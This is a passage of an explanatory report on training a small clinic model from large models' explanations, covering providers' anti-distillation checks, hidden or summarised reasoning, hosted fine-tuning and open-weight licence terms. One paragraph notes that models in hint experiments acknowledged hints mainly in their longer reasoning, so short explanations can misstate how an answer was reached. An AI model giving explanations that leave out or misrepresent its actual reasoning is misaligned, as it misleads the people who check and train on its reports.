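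The providers' defences could affect a clinic or a university training a small model under its own name, even though none of these measures is aimed at one. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts that concentrate on one ability, and a few thousand requests to explain referral letters fit that description. It also looks for prompts that ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is close to supplying a mark and asking for an explanation, as the clinic does. The clinic's single account is easy to distinguish from hundreds of coordinated ones, but an automatic system may not always do so. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational and research accounts, and is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. It doesn't intend these to harm ordinary customers, but a customer with permission to distil might not notice if its training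 data had become slightly worse.

American sanctions could also affect the choice of model. Just Security notes that freezing Chinese laboratories' assets would raise hard questions for American firms with products built on those laboratories' open-weight models. A clinic in the United States that chose DeepSeek as its teacher would have to keep track of any such sanctions. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models used in many of the studies above, was not among the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February.

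### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Many large models write long reasoning before they answer, and providers have an incentive to hide it because it is valuable training material for competitors. OpenAI has withheld the full reasoning of its commercial reasoning models since 2024 and shows a summary at most. Anthropic has returned summaries for some Claude models. Zhou describes a "preserved thinking" function that Anthropic added in October 2026, which makes the reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing the conversation history.

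The clinic may therefore receive a text that is two steps away from the reasoning behind the answer. Suppose the teacher decides for itself whether a letter is urgent. In its hidden reasoning, it might check whether the patient lost seven kilograms by dieting, find no mention of a diet in the letter, and settle on "urgent". The summary might mention only the weight loss and the trouble swallowing, and the two-sentence explanation would present both as if the decision had been simple. Such explanations would leave out the check for dieting, so a student trained on them might mark a letter urgent even when the patient had been trying to lose weight.

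Hiding the reasoning also removes evidence about faithfulness, because models in the hint experiments acknowledged the hints mainly in their longer reasoning. If the clinic received that reasoning, it could at least search it for mentions of a letterhead.

Not having the teacher's full reasoning matters little if a nurse has already marked the letter, because the staff can check the explanation without knowing how the teacher composed it. If the student has to make the decision, an open-weight teacher has an advantage, because the clinic can store all of the teacher's reasoning and train on as much as it wants.

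### Hosted students and open-weight teachers

Providers also offer to fine-tune one of their smaller models on a large model's answers, which the customer collects, and then host the result. OpenAI's Permitted Exception explicitly covers this, so there is no dispute over whether the student competes with OpenAI. But the customer doesn't receive the student's parameters, so the clinic would have to send every real letter to the provider for as long as it used the student. That may suit an organisation that wants lower costs and has a suitable data agreement, but it defeats the clinic's purpose. Training a local model on the hosted student's explanations wouldn't solve this, because those are the provider's output too.

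Using an open-weight teacher avoids the ban on training competing models only if the teacher's licence has no such ban. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model's output to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. The Llama 3.1 licence, released in July 2024, dropped that ban, so Woo's team could use a Llama 3.1 teacher. It still requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to begin the model's name with "Llama" and to display "Built with Llama". Neither condition should apply to a student that stays inside the clinic. The terms for Google's earlier Gemma models treated a student trained on Gemma's output as a derivative of Gemma, so Gemma's restrictions on use applied to the student too.

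The simplest licences are Apache 2.0, which covers the Qwen3 models, and MIT, which covers DeepSeek-R1. Neither restricts training on a model's output, and DeepSeek states that distillation is allowed. OpenAI also released GPT-OSS under Apache 2.0, so a clinic can have an OpenAI model write its explanations without being bound by the clause on competing models, provided it runs the model itself or rents a machine from a company whose terms don't add a similar clause. The clinic should also check the student model's licence and keep dated copies of both licences, along with any written permission from a provider.
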